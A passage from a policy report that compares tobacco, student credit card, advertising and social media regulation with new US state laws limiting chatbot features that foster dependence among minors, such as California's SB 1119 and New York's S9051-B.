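The teen version may also be a safer way to win the same customers. Parents are more likely to allow a chatbot that refuses to flirt and helps with algebra, and a 15-year-old who uses it may become a subscriber at 18. OpenAI says that Study Hours make it easier to turn "better study habits into a routine". If that works, teenagers will open ChatGPT at the same time every day. The teen version may therefore encourage habitual use, even though it discourages attachment and reliance. A firm that charges a flat fee loses little revenue from break reminders,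 because it gains from regular visits rather than long ones.

All three motives could be involved, and most of the features fit more than one. Quiet hours are harder to explain as a way to win customers because they can prevent visits, but they also reassure parents. OpenAI promises to measure how the teen version works and publish what it learns. The most revealing result would be a feature that helped teenagers but made them return less often, because OpenAI would have to decide whether to keep it.

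## How the law came to limit marketing to the young

Cigarette makers, banks, advertisers and social media companies had reasons to win customers young long before chatbot firms did, and American law eventually limited how each of them did so. Some rules banned giveaways, while others restricted advertising, data collection or product design. Cigarettes are the closest precedent for offering a habit-forming product below cost, and student credit cards are the closest for deals on campus.

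### Cigarettes: replacement customers and free samples

A cigarette company loses customers every year because they quit or die. OxyRomandie's *Key tobacco industry documents related to youth smoking* lists a 1982 research document in which R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, called younger adults "the only source of replacement smokers". By the company's figures, fewer than 31% of smokers started after 18 and only 5% after 24. Reynolds also expected loyal young smokers to smoke more as they aged, which would raise its market share even if it attracted no other customers.

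Young customers seem to be worth much more to a cigarette company than to a chatbot firm, because a smoker's spending grows for years and few smokers change brands. The *Mangini report*, a summary of Reynolds's documents that is fiercely critical of the company, says smokers typically stay with their first brand for many years. It concludes that Reynolds needed children. The 1982 document refers only to "younger adult" smokers, but if more than two-thirds of smokers had started by 18, a company looking for people who had not yet chosen a brand would mostly have found teenagers.

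Reynolds also knew that price affected whether people started smoking. SourceWatch's *NBER Models of Price Sensitivity by Age/Sex* describes a confidential 1982 memo in which Reynolds researcher Diane Burrows compared how age groups, including 12- to 17-year-olds, responded to price increases. She warned that losing the young mattered most in the long run because it meant "drying up the supply of new smokers to replace the old".

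Cigarette companies kept the first packs cheap with coupons and discounts, and handed out free samples at concerts and on city streets. A sample could also reach the smoker's friends. *Manipulating Young Adult Smokers* reproduces part of a 1984 Reynolds report on sampling, which describes the pack a young smoker lays on the table as a message to their peers. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Company Quotes on Marketing to Kids* (2026) quotes a document from Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, that describes attracting new smokers and developing them into "a young adult franchise" as the key to building a brand.

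The public learned of this reasoning years later, largely through lawsuits. The Roanoke Times' *Secret Report Suggested RJR Pitch to Kids* (1996) describes court papers filed in Minnesota that revealed another Reynolds report from 1984. That report cited federal research showing that people start smoking as early as 12 and rarely after 25, and it suggested advertising aggressively to the young.

In 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay over $200 billion, according to *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026). They also agreed to stop advertising on billboards and public transport, to stop using cartoon characters, and to hand out free samples only in places that admitted no minors.

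The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to ban free cigarettes nationwide in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in 2009, and the ban took effect in 2010. In 2016 the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes. Manufacturers argued that giving away samples was free speech, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2019.

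Smoking among American high-school students fell from about 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. The settlement's advertising limits may have contributed, but the companies also raised prices by about 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed it. Higher prices deter teenagers from smoking. The effect of the 2010 ban on free samples is even harder to isolate, since youth smoking had already been falling for more than a decade.

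The companies responded to the advertising limits by cutting prices. Their annual marketing spending more than doubled, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003, and most of the 2003 total went on discounts. The ban on free samples did not stop this, because a company can still sell a pack cheaply with a coupon. A similar ban on free AI plans would be just as easy to get round if a firm could charge students a dollar for the year.

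The e-cigarette company Juul repeated much of this history within a few years. It launched its product in 2015 with parties, young models and free samples. By 2019 more than a quarter of high-school students were using e-cigarettes. States sued Juul, accusing it of marketing to minors, and it agreed to pay them more than $1 billion in settlements that also restricted its marketing. By 2024 the share of high-school students using e-cigarettes had dropped to about 8%, although the pandemic, a higher legal age for buying tobacco and limits on flavours may explain part of the drop.

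Many teenagers who still used e-cigarettes had moved from Juul to fruit-flavoured disposable brands, which suggests that they were more dependent on nicotine than on Juul. Restricting one company therefore protected teenagers but also helped its rivals, and the same could happen if a regulator or court restricted only one chatbot.

### Credit cards on campus

In the 1990s and 2000s, banks set up tables on American campuses and gave T-shirts, pizza and other gifts to students who applied for a credit card. Banks also paid many colleges and alumni associations to help them reach students. A $10 gift was a small price for a customer who might keep the card for years. A student who carried a $1,000 balance at 18%, for example, would pay the bank about $180 a year in interest.

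Members of Congress proposed limits from 1999 because students had run up credit card debts they could not repay. In 2009 Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability, Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act. Since February 2010, applicants under 21 have needed either an adult co-signer or proof that they can make the payments themselves. The Act also bans card companies from offering students gifts for applying on campus or at college events. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, the campus restrictions extend 1,000 feet beyond college grounds.

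The CARD Act reduced credit card ownership among people under 21. Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak (2016), in *The CARD Act and Young Borrowers*, compared them with slightly older people before and after the law changed. Those under 21 became 8 percentage points, or 15%, less likely to have a card, which implies a fall from about 53% to 45%. Those who had a card were 35% more likely to have a co-signed one.

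It is less clear that people under 21 needed this protection. In an earlier paper, *Are young borrowers bad borrowers?*, Debbaut, Ghent and Kudlyak found that young borrowers were among the least likely to have a serious credit card default. Parents may have paid some of the young borrowers' debts. A low default rate also doesn't rule out harm, because a student can pay interest every month for years without defaulting, which is very profitable for the bank.

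*When Consumer Financial Protection Spills Over* finds that some students borrowed elsewhere instead after the campus restrictions. Student loan borrowing rose by 8.4%, and by 14% among less affluent students, compared with new first-year students whom campus marketing would not yet have reached. The researchers calculate that students were better off overall. Grades and on-time graduation also improved after the Act, but the recession and other changes at colleges could have affected both.

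Studies of consumer rules often miss this kind of substitution. *When Nudges Spill Over* (Grodzicki, Brown and Medina, 2023) cites a survey of 174 attempts to steer people's behaviour, which found that researchers rarely measured the effect on choices that weren't targeted. A study of limits on student AI plans would need to check whether students studied unaided or moved to another chatbot's free version.

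Banks found ways around the rules. *Lenders still skirting credit card marketing restrictions on campus* reports that Jim Hawkins, a law professor at the University of Houston, found that lenders were still marketing to students much as before. Banks also made agreements with colleges to offer students debit and prepaid cards, which the Act's limits on credit did not cover.

Google's pizza voucher for British students who create a study notebook looks a lot like the gifts that credit card companies once handed out. The CARD Act would not cover the voucher even on an American campus, because an AI plan is not credit. But the Act shows that American lawmakers will protect people aged 18 to 20 from marketing, even though they are legally adults. Most people that age could claim the free student plans that Google and OpenAI offer.

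### Advertisements that children cannot recognise

By the 1970s, American children were watching thousands of television advertisements a year, many of them for sweets and sugary cereals. Psychologists had found that young children often do not realise an advertisement is trying to sell them something. Adults can discount an advertisement's claims because they know the advertiser wants their money, but a four-year-old who does not know this has no reason to be sceptical.

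In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, put the lawyer Tracy Westen in charge of writing a rule on television advertising to children. Westen recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* that the FTC first proposed to ban all such advertising to children too young to understand its purpose. For children aged roughly 8 to 11, it proposed to ban advertisements for the sugary foods that did most damage to teeth. Advertisers of other sugary foods would have had to pay for messages about health and nutrition.

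The FTC has said that most of its cases about advertising to children involved deception, or misleading people who behave reasonably. But an advertisement could be truthful and still take advantage of a child who did not know what it was for. Foote and Mnookin (1980) note in *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* that the FTC's main legal basis was therefore "unfairness", a broader standard with few precedents.

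The advertising industry had been trying to prevent such a rule for several years. BBB National Programs' *The Evolution of CARU* describes how the industry set up its own body to review advertisements for children in the early 1970s, when critics were already calling for a ban. OpenAI may have created its teen version of ChatGPT for a similar reason.

The FTC held hearings and collected written evidence, which together ran to tens of thousands of pages, but it made no rule. According to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017), advertisers lobbied heavily and persuaded Congress to take away the FTC's power to make rules against unfair advertising to children. Congress did this in a 1980 law, which Nader (1999) condemns in *Why is the Government Protecting Corporations That Prey on Kids?* as protection for "adults who prey on children".

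The effort faced a practical obstacle as well as lobbying. When the FTC's staff recommended ending it in 1981, they still thought young children could not evaluate advertisements. But young children were a minority of the audience for most of the programmes they watched. A rule covering only programmes watched mostly by young children would have missed much of the advertising those children saw, and a broader rule would have affected many adults and older children.

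In 1990 Congress passed a narrower law that limits advertising during children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 minutes at weekends. The limit reduces how many advertisements children can see but does not help them recognise one.

A chatbot firm can treat users of different ages differently, so it does not face the problem that the FTC's staff could not solve. But persuasion may be harder to recognise in a chat than on television. A television advertisement interrupts the programme, whereas a compliment that keeps a teenager talking to a chatbot is part of the conversation.

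### From data to design

The internet gave companies a new reason to attract children, because websites could collect children's names, addresses and interests as well as show them advertisements. In 1998 the FTC found that 89% of the children's websites it examined collected personal information, and that few of the sites involved parents. That October Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13.

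Congress passed COPPA unusually quickly, probably because the web industry was young and few people defended collecting a child's address in secret. But the law had an obvious loophole, because a general service is responsible only if it knows that a user is under 13. This gave companies a reason not to find out how old their users were. Many set a minimum age of 13 and asked for a date of birth, which children learned to lie about, and many children under 13 now use chatbots that officially exclude them.

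The FTC has updated its rules under the Act twice. In 2013 it extended them to photographs, locations and the identifiers that advertisers use to follow people between websites. In 2025 it required separate parental consent before companies share children's data for targeted advertising, and limited how long they can keep it. The proposed change closest to a rule against dependence would have stopped companies from using children's data to send notifications that encourage them to stay online, but the FTC left it out of the final version.

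In 2022 the FTC took action against the design of a product as well as its use of data. Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million in two settlements. It paid $275 million over allegations that it had collected children's data without consent and exposed them to strangers by switching on voice and text chat by default. The other $245 million was for refunds, over allegations that confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident and that Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges. These practices may have raised revenue, but the FTC did not accuse Epic of making Fortnite too hard to stop playing.

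Britain had already gone further with its Children's Code, which took full effect in September 2021. Under the code, companies should put the child's interests first when they design online services that children under 18 are likely to use. Privacy settings must be high by default, and companies should not nudge children into giving up more data than they need to.

In the weeks before the deadline, YouTube switched off autoplay by default for teenagers, TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening, and Instagram began making under-16s' new accounts private. These companies were also under pressure in the United States, so the code may not have been the only cause. Because they made the changes well beyond Britain, its rules may have influenced what teenagers saw elsewhere.

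### Social media on trial

Section 230, a US law, generally protects American internet companies from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young people who say social media harmed them have therefore focused on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the user never reaches the end. On this theory, a feed that a child can't stop using is a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, and its maker is at fault whatever the posts contain.

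The first such case to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted as a child. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial in June. Meta has appealed, arguing that teenagers' mental health cannot be "linked to a single app", and in July Google said YouTube would appeal too.

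For Meta and Google, $6 million is a trivial sum. But the case was one of more than 3,000 in a single California proceeding (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). If every case ended with a similar award, the total would be about $18 billion.

The next cases did not show whether other juries would agree. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two young people chosen for test trials settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube also settled with two teenagers whose joint trial was due to begin in November. Legal experts told Bansal that it is hard to prove a particular feature harmed a particular person, so the companies may have good defences, but they do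 not trust juries to accept them. Settlements are not admissions of liability and set no legal precedent.

State governments have won larger sums. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. Meta said it would appeal both decisions.

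The judge did not order Meta to remove infinite scroll or autoplay because its competitors use the same features and would gain if only Meta had to remove them, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). As in Ichihashi and Kim's example of two rival services, a rule that applied to every competing firm could leave users better off without hurting the firms.

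Meta's settlement with 47 states and several territories later in August reflected the same concern. Meta denied wrongdoing but guaranteed $12 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. If they do, Meta must also tighten its own limits on teenagers. TikTok made a similar agreement with Alabama in September. It will pay $116.2 million initially and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for Meta's arrangement, which she describes as paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors.

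Under the settlement, Meta must block teenagers' access between midnight and 6 a.m., stop notifications during school hours and set a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can change. It must also let teenagers switch to a feed that is not personalised. As before, infinite scroll is still allowed. It is too early to know whether these changes reduce compulsive use.

The settlement's guaranteed $12 billion is about 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. If he is right, Meta may have earned more from these features over the years than it will pay for them, so the settlement does not necessarily show that they were a bad investment.

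### California's ban on addictive features

On 10 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. Common Sense Media, which supported the law, lists personalised feeds and autoplay among the features it covers, and says that no legislator voted against it. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) adds infinite scroll. Newsom signed a separate law on chatbots the same day.

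AB 1709 deals with the New Mexico judge's concern because it applies to competing platforms as well as Meta's. It also regulates design directly, whereas a time limit leaves the platforms just as tempting during use.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto the bill. It argued that the bill defined addictive features so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from "essential information and experiences". Supporters can answer that companies may still offer younger users accounts without those features, but a company will do so only if it expects to benefit. If a 14-year-old with a plain feed brings in $10 a year from advertising and costs $12 to serve and to check for age, the company would save money by excluding them. The Foundation could therefore be right about the law's effect even though the law permits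 such accounts.

Ingham (2026), in *California bans 'addictive' social media features for under-16s*, says technology companies will probably challenge the law in court. American courts often treat decisions about what to show users as protected speech. In 2023, a federal judge blocked an earlier California law modelled on Britain's Children's Code. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some critics of the Meta settlement doubt that a law or court could constitutionally have imposed its restrictions.

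### What the rules acted on, and how long they took

| Case | What the rule acts on | Time taken | How firms responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette settlement | Mostly persuasion | 14 years from Reynolds's 1984 reports to 1998 | Spent far more on discounts |
| Ban on free cigarettes | Price | 14 years from the FDA's first attempt in 1996 to 2010 | Kept using coupons and other discounts |
| Student credit cards | Gifts and who can get a card | 10 years from the first proposals in Congress to 2009 | Offered students debit and prepaid cards |
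| Children's television | Persuasion | 12 years from the FTC's proposal to the 1990 limits | Regulated themselves and lobbied Congress |
| Children's privacy | Data | A few months in 1998 | Set a minimum age of 13 |
| AB 1709 | Design | 5 years from press reports on Instagram's harms in 2021 | Expected to sue |

A distant penalty does little to deter a firm. If a company knows that it will pay $100 million in 14 years for something it does today, then at an annual discount factor of 0.9 the penalty is equivalent to paying about $23 million now. If the penalty comes after five years, the equivalent is about $59 million. An executive who expects to leave the company in three years may ignore either penalty.

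Lawmakers have tended to start with the practices that are easiest to describe. It is simple to ban free cigarettes, or T-shirts given to people who apply for credit cards, but both bans left firms with close substitutes. Rules on design could be harder to evade if they cover the features that make people return, but lawmakers first have to define those features narrowly enough to avoid banning useful ones.

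Company documents helped in the tobacco cases because they showed a motive the companies had not publicly admitted. Among firms that now sell chatbots, the nearest equivalent is Google's slides about winning loyal customers through schools, although they concern other products.

### Where the comparison with chatbots breaks down

A non-smoker who misses out on a free pack of cigarettes loses nothing worth having, whereas a free year of Gemini may help a student pass chemistry. A ban on free plans would also affect students unequally, since those with money could still pay $20 a month.

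Such a ban could even help firms at students' expense. In the earlier two-year example, the student paid $4.60 a month in the first year and $16 a month in the second. If the law prohibited prices below the firm's cost of $10, the first-year price would rise to $10 and the total in present value would rise from $19 to $24.40, with the firm keeping the difference. Higher cigarette prices can benefit young people by deterring them from smoking, but higher chatbot prices would benefit students only if the harm from dependence outweighed what they gain from using chatbots.

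The evidence of dependence is also much weaker for AI than for cigarettes. Nicotine's effects on the brain make quitting physically unpleasant, and decades of research link teenage smoking to adult smoking and early death. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment on phone use, most of the change in habit had faded within weeks, and nobody has yet followed students for years after they received a free AI plan.

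But a chatbot, unlike a cigarette, can adapt to the person using it. Shahid objects to comparing cigarettes with Meta's platforms for a similar reason. Meta collects information about its users and lets advertisers target them, including emotionally vulnerable minors. A chatbot that remembers a teenager's quarrels and fears could tailor its responses to them, so the history of cigarettes may understate the risk for a small number of lonely users.

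AI firms' campus offers resemble those for student credit cards, but the harm from dependence on AI is harder to notice and measure. Debt shows up on a monthly bill, whereas a student who is losing the ability to write an essay may not find out until the exam. Researchers can measure debt from credit records, but measuring lost skills requires tests that firms and universities rarely run.

A two-hour daily limit would also cost a chatbot firm that charges a flat fee much less than it costs a social media company. Rules against prompting users to return every day would affect the chatbot firm's profits more. The legal position may differ too, because social media companies can argue that the harm came from other people's posts, while a chatbot firm's own model writes the replies.

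Most of the rules on advertising, data and design cover minors, whereas the free student plans are for adults. Among the precedents, only the credit card rules and the current minimum age of 21 for buying tobacco protect people aged 18 to 20. Congress adopted both because it believed the products were doing serious harm. The evidence that a free AI plan harms the average student is so far much weaker.

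## Laws on children's chatbots and what they do to the incentive

The fifth premise holds only if a firm gains more from dependence than it loses, and legal penalties can add to its losses. Until recently, American law imposed almost no penalty for making a child dependent on a chatbot. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, was an early attempt to change that. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires firms to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for mental health crises. For minors, it also requires periodic breaks and bans sexual content.

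By June 2026, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, which IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026) describes as "more alike than they are different". Two laws signed that autumn, in California and New York, go further by restricting several features that create dependence.

### Adam's Law in California

Legislators named California's SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. According to court filings and his family, ChatGPT had discouraged him from asking his parents for help. In *A Victory for Children*, Senator Steve Padilla's office blames the death on "coaching by ChatGPT"; OpenAI has denied responsibility. The bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

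The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces in full, protects users under 18. Most of its rules start on 1 July 2027. Firms that admit minors will have to set four limits by default:

- the chatbot does not use past conversations in new ones;
- it sends no push notifications;
- a single session lasts at most one hour;
- total use is at most two hours a day.

Only a parent can change these settings, so they stay in place for a child whose parent never links an account.

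Firms must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. The same duty covers asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The chatbot may praise a child, but not excessively or in a way that is "disproportionate to the context".

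The memory rule has several exceptions. A chatbot can remember what it needs to keep a child safe or to apply the child's preferences, including in education. From age 16, teenagers can reopen old conversations as long as the firm does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. A firm can apparently switch on full memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has controls that stop memory from weakening its other protections.

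Advertising also remains legal. A firm may not target ads using personal information from a child's chats, but it may use the child's age, rough location and device, or an interest in a product that the child shows in the current session. A 15-year-old who asks about running shoes can therefore see an ad for them. ChatGPT's ads earn most when a user is about to buy something, so the law leaves much of their value intact.

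Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Independent auditors must check large firms' compliance by 2029, but firms with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. That exemption presumably covers nearly all companion apps, even though they depend more on users' attachment than ChatGPT does.

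SB 1119 may also leave a temporary gap. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors without setting a date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January. If the deletion does too, California will have neither the old rules nor most of the new ones for the first half of 2027.

### Why OpenAI supported the law

In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) praised SB 1119 for combining protections with continued access to AI, and for recognising that "AI is not social media". It particularly wanted to keep memory. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns and lets teenagers continue long projects "without starting over". Both are benefits, but having to start over also makes it harder to switch to a rival.

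Supporting the law probably cost OpenAI little, because it had just launched ChatGPT for Teens, which already followed many of the same rules. Some competitors would have to build something similar. OpenAI also had an interest in a compromise. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that it and OpenAI had merged their competing ballot initiatives on children's AI safety, which would have put the question to California's voters. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules on advanced AI, which could spare it from following a different law in every state.

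The final version was also easier on firms than earlier drafts. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that legislators narrowed families' right to sue on the Friday before the vote, the date on OpenAI's letter. It is unclear whether OpenAI's lobbying influenced the change. Under the final text, a family can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. A family would probably have no case if their 15-year-old's only problem was being unable to stop opening the app.

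### New York's twelve banned features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and firms have until 1 January 2027 to comply. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that firms may not offer to minors. These are features that:

- suggest the chatbot is human, alive or able to feel emotions;
- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them;
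- present replies as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's emotions without being asked;
- use personal or health information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago;
- deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature;
- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies;
- promote self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse;
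- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from adults;
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
- produce sexually explicit material.

The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it applies to ChatGPT and Gemini as well as companion apps. It exempts research and technical tools, such as a chemistry chatbot, only if they cannot discuss anything else. A general assistant with a study mode would still be covered.

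New York also protects users whose age a firm has not checked. A firm may offer the twelve features only after establishing that a user is an adult, so a 40-year-old who skips the age check must get the restricted version. Users can declare themselves minors, but a firm cannot rely on a user's word that they are an adult.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also make a firm give up the profits from a violation and destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. For a firm that has trained its main model on teenagers' chats, losing the model could be far worse than the fine.

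### Which kinds of dependence the laws reduce

| What keeps a minor using the product | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Notifications off and time limits by default; no urging the child to return | Only a ban on putting engagement ahead of safety |
| Attachment | No romantic interest, claims of emotion or excessive praise | No claims of emotion or a relationship; no flattery or emotional appeals |
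| Switching costs from memory | Memory off by default, with exceptions | No use of older personal information |
| Reliance for schoolwork | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| A low or zero price | No rule | No rule |

The rules on attachment fit the evidence well, because they target the relationship-seeking replies that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. New York bans most of these replies, and California bans many of them. The memory rules may reduce attachment less, because memory had little effect on it in the same trial. But they reduce what a teenager would lose by moving to another chatbot.

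Both laws would probably stop a chatbot from pleading with a child, but they are less likely to stop it from hinting that it has one more thing to say. Such a hint contains no emotional appeal and doesn't openly discourage a break, yet it delayed goodbyes more than any other reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

California's time limits could even save a firm money. A teenager who sends 300 messages a day costs a firm $18 a month at the 0.2 cents a message assumed earlier. If the two-hour limit cut this to 120 messages a day, the monthly cost would fall to $7.20. Switching off notifications is more likely to reduce profits, although a teenager who opens the app out of habit before every assignment doesn't need a reminder to use it.

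The daily limit also applies to each firm separately, so a teenager who has spent two hours on ChatGPT can spend another two on Gemini. The limit may reduce dependence on any one firm without much reducing dependence on chatbots in general.

Neither law stops a chatbot from writing a pupil's essays, although Bastani and colleagues' trial offers some of the best evidence of harm to young users. Under both laws, a firm can also still test several versions of its chatbot and release the one with the most return visits, as long as its replies follow the rules. Tennessee has tried to regulate training itself, with a law enacted in 2026 that bans training a chatbot to be manipulative, according to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*.

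### Restrict, exclude or wait

A firm can respond to these laws by offering minors a restricted chatbot or by excluding them until they turn 18. California makes exclusion attractive. A firm that bars minors must still determine users' ages and explain publicly how it does so, but it avoids most of the other duties.

Suppose a 15-year-old will be worth $100 to a firm if they are a customer at 18. Serving them until then costs $3 a year, whether the firm spends it all on computing or part of it on complying with the law. The chances below are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.

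| What the firm does until the user is 18 | Cost over three years | Chance of having the customer at 18 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers the ordinary chatbot | $9 | 40% | $31 |
| Offers a restricted chatbot | $9 | 35% | $26 |
| Excludes the user | $0 | 20% | $20 |

Without a law, the firm earns $5 more from the ordinary chatbot than from the restricted one. The expected cost of a $5,000 penalty exceeds that gain if the firm's chance of paying it is more than one in 1,000. For New York's maximum penalty of $25,000, the threshold is one in 5,000. If the $5,000 penalty came 14 years later, as in the cigarette case, the threshold would still be only about one in 230, at an annual discount factor of 0.9.

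The penalties are therefore large compared with what one young user is worth to a firm. But they will deter firms only if prosecutors bring cases and courts impose penalties close to the maximum. Firms may also doubt that a court would count every user who received too much praise.

With these figures, the firm would rather restrict its chatbot than exclude teenagers, because early use makes them more likely to be customers later. A companion app with high churn might expect only $20 from the same person at 18. It would then lose $2 by offering the restricted version and gain $4 by waiting until the person turned 18. General-purpose assistants would tend to keep teenagers, and companion apps would tend to turn them away. Before SB 1119 passed, OpenAI had already chosen to keep teenagers and Character.AI to turn them away, although Character.AI also faced lawsuits.

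A firm that waits until users turn 18 still has an incentive to make them dependent after that. It can then switch on notifications and memory and give the chatbot a warmer manner, and Google can offer a free student plan. SB 1119 is unclear on whether a firm could also build a profile from conversations it stored before the user turned 18.

### Action in Washington and abroad

The FTC may already have some of the evidence that outsiders need to judge the fifth premise. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies measure harm to children and how they "monetize user engagement" (FTC, 2025). The inquiry is a study without a specific enforcement purpose. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) covers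 a separate, broader investigation.

The House passed a package on children's online safety in June 2026, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the Senate had a competing measure. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the House package's chatbot provisions would require disclosure, mental health safeguards and a break after three hours of uninterrupted use.

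Hagen (2026) reports in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that a Senate committee unanimously approved the bill in August. ITIF (2026) reports that the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits and switch off rewards and notifications, also advanced out of committee. Congress had enacted neither bill when New York acted in October.

States can also use their existing consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

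Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under EU data protection law, citing its age checks. The EU's AI Act also requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to AI. Australia's online safety codes require companion apps to check ages before they allow sexually explicit conversations. Britain's Children's Code predates ChatGPT but is broad enough to cover chatbots that children are likely to use.

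In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services that address dependence more directly. The draft would bar firms from making addiction or dependence a design goal and require them to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Unlike the main rules in California and New York, it would protect adults as well as children.

### Students over 18

The free student plans are almost entirely outside these laws. Google requires students on its free plans to be at least 18. SB 1119 and New York's law don't protect users once a firm has checked that they are 18 or older. SB 1119 also exempts colleges that provide a chatbot exclusively for educational use.

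In a letter to colleagues about SB 243, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) quoted OpenAI's statement that "over 500,000 students and faculty" at California State University had received ChatGPT licences, and presented this as part of an effort to reach young people. But neither SB 243 nor SB 1119 limits such licensing agreements with universities.

Pricing gets little attention elsewhere either. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts bills under headings such as disclosure, age verification, content, data protection and liability, but has no heading for discounts or free trials. A few measures cover adults, including a Virginia bill on emotional dependence that Public Citizen lists as carried over to 2027, but even that bill concerns the chatbot's design, not its price.

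Strict rules for minors may lead firms to loosen limits for adults, because a firm that can tell the two apart can restrict only minors. In October 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, an earlier California bill on minors and companion chatbots. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025) says that less than 24 hours later, Sam Altman announced plans to allow erotica for "verified adults". That group would include first-year students aged 18.

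The laws do not cover adult students, so they do nothing to change a firm's incentive to offer those students a free year. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently from children, because they can vote and sign contracts, and the evidence that a free plan harms them is weak.

### Objections and replies

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) makes the most detailed case against many of these rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, published the report. It supports parental controls, help for suicidal children and labels on paid content, but opposes bans, universal age checks, mandatory time limits and rules against sycophancy.

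Ambrose argues that a ban would cut young people off from help available at any hour, including to those with nobody else to talk to. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. California and New York avoid an outright ban, but a firm may still bar minors itself if serving them costs more than it brings in.

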